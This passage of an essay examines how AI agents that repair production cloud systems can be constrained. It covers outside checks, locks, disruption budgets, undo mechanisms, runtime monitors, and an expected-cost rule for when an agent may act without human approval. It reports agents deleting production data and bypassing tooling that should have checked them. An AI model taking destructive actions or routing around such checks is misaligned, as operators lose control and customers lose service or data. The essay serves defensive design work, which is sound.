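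Ashby presents the argument as a game between a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a column as its response, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible. No column contains the same outcome twice, so if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes.

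Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns. Any one outcome can appear at most once in each column, so it can cover at most three rows. The regulator will therefore end up with at least three different outcomes, however well it plays. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the minimum is *r/c*. If *V* stands for variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

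Ashby gives the example of a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in distance and brightness. To get uniform pictures, the photographer needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

Under the law, a regulator is also limited by what it can perceive, because it can't respond differently to two states that look the same to it. Ashby compares such a regulator to a railway signalman who knows there is fog but not where the trains are. Eight yes-or-no facts about a system allow 256 combinations. An agent that can read only five of them can distinguish 32 cases, each covering eight real states. The operator who couldn't see the colleague's maintenance had this problem in the ten-server restart at 85% load. It was right to go ahead if every other server was running and to wait if one was out, but the traffic graph looked the same in both cases.

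*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that engineers should make sure the information channel is adequate before they try to improve the agent's decisions. A more capable model may infer more from the same readings, but it can't distinguish two states that produce identical readings. Hochstein stresses that the extra complexity the law requires makes a controller harder for people to understand when it fails, and he gives the crash of Air France flight 447 as an example.

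Taken literally, the law might seem to make the control of any large service hopeless, since no agent can represent every state. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a popular version, in which the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, isn't true in general. It leaves out buffering, the variety that a system absorbs without any response. If *K* is the amount absorbed, the minimum becomes

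*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses) − *K*.

A bacterium, for example, survives in a complicated environment with only two actions, moving about at random either more or less.

In a production system, headroom is a buffer of this kind. At 85% load, restarting one of ten servers is safe only if no other server is out. At 75%, it is safe with up to one other server out, and at 55%, with up to three. The restart at 55% is thus safe in four different states (*K* is two bits), and the agent doesn't need to know which of them the system is in. An operator can therefore make up for some missing information by buying spare machines.

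Conant and Ashby later argued that a successful and efficient regulator must form a model of what it regulates. The model can leave out differences that don't affect the right response, so an agent needs far less than a complete model of the system. But the law gives only a minimum number of distinctions and doesn't identify which ones matter. The eight items in the table come from outages that people have already explained, and the next outage may depend on something that isn't in the table.

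### Acting when the state is partly unknown

A thermostat in a water bath reacts to a cold flask only once the temperature starts to fall, so it can never hold the temperature perfectly constant. Ashby points out that imperfect control is often good enough. If harm comes in degrees, small errors can give a regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones. An agent can do the same by acting in small steps, measuring the effect on users after each one, and stopping if things get worse.

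In the group of twenty, the agent can ask the load balancer to move the faulty server's traffic to the other 17, a quarter at a time, before it restarts the server. If the 78% covers all twenty servers and traffic stays steady, the load on those 17 rises from 86.7% to 87.9%, 89.2%, 90.5% and finally 91.8%. If responses slow down sharply at 89%, the real limit is lower than the rated one, and the agent doesn't need to know why. As long as the faulty server can still handle the traffic, the agent can send it back within seconds, which it couldn't do after starting a restart.

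This method might even have helped against November's defect. In the invented example with 86 gateways, email alone takes 60 units of traffic, and a gateway fails at 75% load. Moving the ten units of Teams traffic one at a time would bring the load to 74.4% after four units and 75.6% after five. If the gateways slowed down noticeably as they approached the limit, an operator could stop while more than half of the Teams traffic was still elsewhere. The real gateways may not have slowed down noticeably before failing, and a failover is sometimes too urgent to do gradually.

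Small steps work only if the harm appears gradually and soon. The first alarms at Kinesis came almost an hour and a half after engineers had finished adding machines, so an agent that paused for ten minutes between steps would have seen nothing wrong. The pause has to be longer than the longest delay between an action and its effect. Kinesis servers took up to an hour to detect new servers, and OpenAI's cached addresses took about 20 minutes to expire. So the agent still needs to know the system's longest delay in advance.

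An agent can't safely test some actions by starting small. If it deletes a few records to find out whether a database is live, those records may belong to customers. Before it starts, it must know whether the system is in production and whether the action can be undone. It can learn some of what it needs to know about load and spare capacity as it proceeds.

The agent also needs clear rules for when to stop. Bilal and colleagues suggest several reasons, including missing evidence and observations that keep contradicting each other. In the group of twenty, the agent could stop if a running server fails to report or if response times rise as the traffic moves. But stopping is safe only if the system can stay as the agent leaves it. A half-finished rollback, for example, leaves some servers on the faulty version. The agent should therefore choose steps that each leave the system able to keep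 running until someone works out what to do next.

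## Which checks should run outside the agent, and when may it act alone?

An agent that has every fact it needs can still skip a check, misread the result, or act after the system has changed. A check in the program that carries out the action runs every time, whoever sends the command. With such checks, letting an agent act alone can do less harm than waiting for a person, but the comparison depends on probabilities that few operators have measured.

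### Why an agent is a weak check on itself

A check inside the agent's reasoning tends to repeat the agent's mistakes. The PocketOS agent guessed that deleting a disk would affect only the test copy. If it had checked whether the command was safe, it would probably have relied on the same guess. Suppose an agent mistakes production for a test system in one task out of 200. A self-check that starts from the same belief catches none of these errors, while an outside program that looks up the account behind each command and identifies it correctly 95% of the time cuts them to one task in 4,000.

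This works only if the agent has no other route to the system. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the hosting company, so a check in PocketOS's own deployment tool would have made no difference.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a design in which agents can act only through a small trusted program, the microkernel. Agents can propose seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, moving traffic away from it or adding capacity. The microkernel checks each proposal and carries out those it accepts. If it rejects one, it returns the reason, and the agent can revise its plan up to three times.

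Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if it made errors or response times more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds.

| What the agents could do | Harmful, in 100 simulated incidents | Harmful, on a live test system |
|---|---|---|
| Use any command | 77% | 27 of 30 |
| Propose the seven actions | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| Propose the seven actions, with a second AI agent reviewing each plan | 4% | 0 of 50 |

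The 24% shows that a permitted action can still be wrong for the situation. In the simulation, review by a second AI model removed most of the remaining harm, so it is a useful addition to the outside check. The live system handled only about 30 requests a second, and Bindschaedler did not test the design at high traffic. We therefore don't know whether it would stop a restart at a busy hour.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot on network configuration, also found that the protection came from the underlying system, which limited damage by keeping each customer's traffic separate. A simpler interface helped agents succeed more often but did not change the rate of collateral damage.

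### Checks at the moment of action

In Bindschaedler's design, each proposal lists its preconditions, and the microkernel tests them when it commits the action. If another change has made one of them false, the microkernel rejects the proposal. This removes most of the gap between checking and acting that caused the DynamoDB outage, but it doesn't help with conditions the proposal leaves out.

A lock stops two operators from changing the same part at once. It needs a time limit, because an agent that crashes would otherwise hold it indefinitely. But a lock with a time limit can expire before its holder has finished. Suppose agent A takes a five-minute lock on a group of servers and then stalls for six minutes. The lock expires, and agent B takes it and removes a server. Agent A then resumes and removes another, assuming it still holds the lock. The usual remedy is to number the locks in order.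 If A's lock is number 41 and B's is 42, the system that carries out commands rejects any command marked 41 once it has received one marked 42.

Operators also have to decide whether the microkernel locks one service, a group of services or a whole cluster. Narrow locks let unrelated repairs run at the same time, but if two services share a database, two agents with separate locks could overload it together.

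A disruption budget limits how many copies of a program can be out of service at once. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives the example of a program with five copies, of which four must stay available. The number of further removals allowed is

*healthy copies − required copies*,

which is one here. If a machine then fails, four healthy copies remain and Kubernetes allows no removals until a replacement is ready. The budget can't prevent the machine's failure, but it does count it.

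A budget that requires nine healthy servers would block the ten-server restart while the colleague has one server down for maintenance, because the restart would leave only eight. But Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* explains that a copy counts as healthy if it is marked ready, whatever its load. If all ten servers are ready at 92% load, the budget allows a restart that overloads the other nine.

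An operator could use live traffic to recalculate how many servers are required. Suppose each server can handle 100 requests a second and the operator doesn't want any to exceed 95.

| Requests a second | Servers required | Removals allowed, all ten healthy | Removals allowed, one already out | Fixed budget of nine, all healthy / one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 / 0 |
| 850 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 / 0 |
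| 920 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 0 |

The fixed budget is too strict at 600 requests a second and too loose at 920. Kubernetes accepts only a number or a percentage for the budget, so a separate program would have to keep updating it.

Budgets have other gaps. Kubernetes applies them to requests to evict a copy, but not to commands that delete a copy directly or to rolling upgrades, which follow their own settings. An agent with broad permissions could therefore bypass a budget by accident with an ordinary command. Kubernetes also rounds percentages up, so a budget that lets 30% of copies be unavailable would allow the removal of a program's only copy.

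### The S3 outage of 2017

After an outage of S3, its file storage service, AWS limited how quickly servers could be removed and blocked removals that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how, on 28 February 2017, an engineer followed an established procedure to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing. The engineer entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed many more servers than intended. The extra servers supported two other subsystems, including the index of every object stored in the region.

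Both subsystems then needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown so much in that time that the restart took longer than expected. The service returned to normal more than four hours after the command. For the first two hours, AWS also couldn't update its status page properly, because the tool it used depended on S3.

This command was mistyped and would probably have done harm on any day, so it isn't an example of harm that depends on context. AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum. But the refusal applies to correct commands too, so it guards against a sensible instruction sent when too many servers are already out, as well as a typing error or an AI agent's wrong guess.

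The speed limit leaves time for an automatic stop to work. The stop halts an operation when a measure such as the error rate crosses a threshold, so it can't prevent harm that happens before the measure changes. If a service can spare 12 servers and monitoring takes four minutes to show a shortage, the tool should remove at most three servers a minute. At ten a minute, it would remove 40 before the stop took effect.

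Preventing the Kinesis outage of 2020 would have required an upper limit on fleet size, not a capacity floor, because engineers were adding servers.

### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

Two actions that are each harmless in the system's current state can do harm together. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, in *A Network-State Management Service*, describe an example from Microsoft's data centres in 2014. Two switches, A and B, connect a group of server racks to the rest of the network. One program is trying to shut down A because it is corrupting data, and another is trying to shut down B to upgrade its software. Either shutdown alone is safe, but both together would cut off the racks.

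Microsoft's answer was a system called Statesman, which works in four steps:

1. It records the network's observed state, and each program reads what it needs.
2. Each program writes a proposed state instead of changing the network itself.
3. A checker adds the proposals one at a time to a target state and rejects any that would break a fixed rule, called an invariant.
4. An updater changes the network to match the target.

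If the checker has accepted the shutdown of switch A, it rejects the shutdown of switch B, even while both are still running. A precondition check that read only the live network would find two working switches and approve both requests. The checker therefore has to include actions that the system has accepted but not yet carried out.

Statesman ran in ten data centres with two invariants. Every rack had to stay connected, and 99% of pairs of racks had to keep at least half of their normal capacity. Checking took less than ten seconds even in the largest data centre. But the second invariant depended only on the network's layout, not on how much traffic it carried. If two racks were using 70% of the capacity between them, a change that halved it would pass and leave them needing 140% of the remaining capacity.

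Meta's Shard Manager does similar work for stored data, which is divided into pieces called shards and often copied to several servers. Lee, Guo and colleagues (2021) report in *Shard Manager* that planned work at Meta stopped programs about 1,000 times as often as unplanned failures did. Before restarting or upgrading anything, the cluster manager sends Shard Manager a list of pending operations. Shard Manager approves as many as it can without exceeding its limits on simultaneous operations and on missing copies of any shard. The rest wait for the next round. If two regions each plan a restart that would remove a copy of the same shard, one goes ahead and the other waits.

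Shard Manager can't delay hardware maintenance or kernel upgrades, because Meta would never finish them across all its machines in time if it could. Instead, Shard Manager gets advance notice and can move important work elsewhere first. Operators who gave a check the power to block any action would face the same problem with urgent security patches.

Some programs rank possible actions by predicted effect instead of only accepting or refusing them. When Shard Manager balances load, it evaluates many possible moves and keeps the best. A program could compare an agent's proposed repairs in a similar way. Bindschaedler's program estimates how many services a restart would affect, and in data from Alibaba the median was 8 and the maximum 177. But it builds its map of links between services from records of requests, and when it sampled half of those records, only 46% of the links appeared. A ranking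 based on such a map would place some repairs too high because their side effects were missing from the records.

### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

Another approach is to let the agent try a repair and reverse it if the system gets worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. The group measures severity as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. Only one agent can change the system at a time. Before a repair, it records the system's state, then runs at most 20 commands. If severity is no higher at the end, the repair stays. Otherwise, a separate agent reverses the commands from last to first.

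Stratus refuses commands it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. A rule like that would probably have saved the DataTalks.Club database, if the agent had had no other way to run commands.

Chen and colleagues tested the undo rule on 13 repair problems with the older model GPT-4o.

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved |
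|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, undoing failed ones | 9 of 13 |

So Stratus solved many more problems when it could undo failed attempts. The test systems were small, though, and on a second benchmark eight of its nine successes depended on the fault disappearing when Stratus restarted the affected programs.

Chen and colleagues also prove that severity never rises above its starting level, but the proof covers only the states between repairs. In one of their examples, an upgrade takes a program from three copies to zero, changes it and starts three copies again. Severity goes from 15 to 22 and then down to 11, and the rule accepts the upgrade because 11 is below 15. Users would still have had no service while no copies were running, and at peak load that interruption might be the main harm.

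The proof assumes a perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve. Restoring a setting doesn't recover the requests that failed in the meantime, and it may not end a metastable failure. The lock also covers only Stratus's own agents. If someone else edited the same setting during a repair, an undo could erase their change.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, found that the evidence for safeguards like this comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

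### Predicting an unsafe state

A runtime monitor can also step in before anything has gone wrong. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from records of past runs how often a system moves from one state to another. It then calculates the chance that the agent's current course will stay safe and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. Suppose the records showed that a system in its present state has a 2% chance of becoming overloaded each minute. A ten-minute restart would then have an 18% chance of ending in overload, and a monitor that required a 95% chance of staying safe would stop it.

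Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated self-driving cars and household robots. For the cars, it warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead, without false alarms. For the robots, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept about 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test on production systems, where this monitor would face two difficulties. Experts have to define the unsafe states in advance, and because the method learns from past behaviour, it would have little data on conditions that had rarely or never occurred together in the system, like those at Microsoft in November 2026.

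Past outages show how the different checks complement each other.

| Outside check | Case it could have stopped | Case it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition test at the moment of action | DynamoDB, 2025, if each update had retested the plan's age | Microsoft 365, November 2026, when conditions were within documented limits |
| Lock | Two operators restarting servers in the same group | DynamoDB, 2025, where the programs already used a lock |
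| Disruption budget | The ten-server restart during a colleague's maintenance | Azure gateways, September 2026, which counted as healthy too early |
| Capacity floor | S3, 2017 | Kinesis, 2020, where engineers added servers |
| Automatic stop | Azure's faulty disk service in the South France region, which Gandalf did stop | OpenAI, 2024, where stored addresses hid the damage |
| Undo | A wrong setting that causes errors at once | Slack, 2022, where halting the upgrade did not refill the cache |

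### A rule for acting alone

Once the outside checks have passed, someone still has to decide whether the agent needs a person's approval. Waiting is not free if users are already losing service, and people make mistakes too. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's action does serious harm, *q* the chance that a person's action does, and *L* the loss if it happens. If the outage costs *c* a minute and a person takes *t* minutes to respond, the agent should act alone when

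*pL < ct + qL*.

Suppose an outage costs $10,000 a minute, a person takes 12 minutes to respond, and a wrong action would cost $5 million. If the person has a 0.5% chance of choosing the wrong action, waiting has an expected cost of $145,000: $120,000 in lost service and $25,000 from possible human error. If the agent has a 1% chance of being wrong, acting alone has an expected cost of $50,000, so it should go ahead. At 5%, the expected cost is $250,000, so it should wait. The same restart could carry the lower risk at night and the higher one at peak, so a permission based only on the command would be wrong in one of those cases.

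Dividing by *L* gives the highest risk at which the agent should act:

*p < q + ct/L*,

which is 2.9% here. If traffic at night is a quarter of its peak, both the cost per minute and the possible loss may fall to a quarter, which leaves this limit unchanged. But if the person has to wake up first and takes 25 minutes, the limit rises to 5.5%. For routine maintenance, where waiting costs nothing, the agent should act alone only if it is at least as safe as a person.

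| Change to the example at peak | Agent acts | Agent waits | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $145,000 | Wait |
| Peak load also makes a person five times as likely to err | $250,000 | $245,000 | Almost equal |
| An outside limit confines the damage to a tenth | $25,000 | $122,500 | Act |

The result in the second row depends heavily on treating the agent and the person alike. If a restart is dangerous at peak because of something neither of them knows, waiting for the person adds little protection. In the third row, the agent can act even though its judgement is no better, because a wrong action now costs at most $500,000. That holds only if the limit also stops the agent from repeating the mistake across the other nine-tenths.

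The rule assumes that harm is all or nothing, that the loss is the same whoever causes it, and that the right action would end the outage at once. It is also based only on averages. A company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss should accept only a much lower risk, and one that could lose its only copy of customers' data should rule out the action altogether.

The bigger weakness is that *p* and *q* are seldom known. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's risk is below 2.9%, an operator would need about 102 harmless actions in a row under comparable conditions. An agent that restarts a server at peak once a week would take about two years to reach that number, and the system would have changed by then. Bindschaedler's 50 harmless runs with a reviewing agent are consistent with a true risk of up to 7%. Operators can still use the rule to find out which estimates matter. In the example,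 raising the person's error rate from 0.5% to 1.5% moves the limit only to 3.9%, which would not change either decision.

### What operators permit, and whether approval works

Bilal and colleagues describe autonomy as a ladder and define each step by what the agent can read, what it can change, and which checks it can't bypass. They separate permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out, so an agent can draft a repair without being able to apply it.

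| Level | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Investigate and report | The agent that diagnoses alarms for Amazon's Kiro team |
| Propose | Prepare an exact change and wait for approval | AWS's operations agent, and Microsoft's in Review mode |
| Act within limits | Make permitted changes and report afterwards | Microsoft's agent in Autonomous mode, which refuses deletions |
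| Closed loop | Detect, repair and verify without a person | Stratus, on test systems |

Even read-only agents need some outside control. Somarouthu reports that ten of the Kiro team's agents may notice the same incident at once. A shared record accepts only the first report to another team, which then receives one ticket instead of ten.

The main objection to the "propose" level is that approval becomes routine. According to slides from a 2026 conference talk, published by USENIX, human review doesn't work because people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions", but the slides include no measurement of this. They also list a lack of human oversight as the cause of 97% of AI-related breaches, which would suggest that oversight does some good. As with the financial firms' approval boards, a high approval rate alone wouldn't show whether approval had become routine.

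What matters is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer catches. If that share is *d*, review is worth the delay when

*dpL > ct*.

In the example at peak, the agent's 5% risk has an expected cost of $250,000 and the delay costs $120,000, so the reviewer has to catch at least 48% of harmful proposals to justify the delay. If the risk were 1%, even a perfect reviewer would save only $50,000, less than the delay costs.

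An operator can estimate *d* by occasionally adding a proposal known to be harmful, with execution disabled, and recording whether the reviewer rejects it. If the agent makes 40 proposals a day and 5% are harmful, the reviewer has to find two harmful proposals among 38 good ones, and it is hard to stay attentive to that for weeks. If the rule lets the agent handle 34 of the safer ones alone, the reviewer has only six to study. The reviewer should also get live readings of load and maintenance from a separate source, because someone who reads only the agent's summary is likely to accept any mistake in it.
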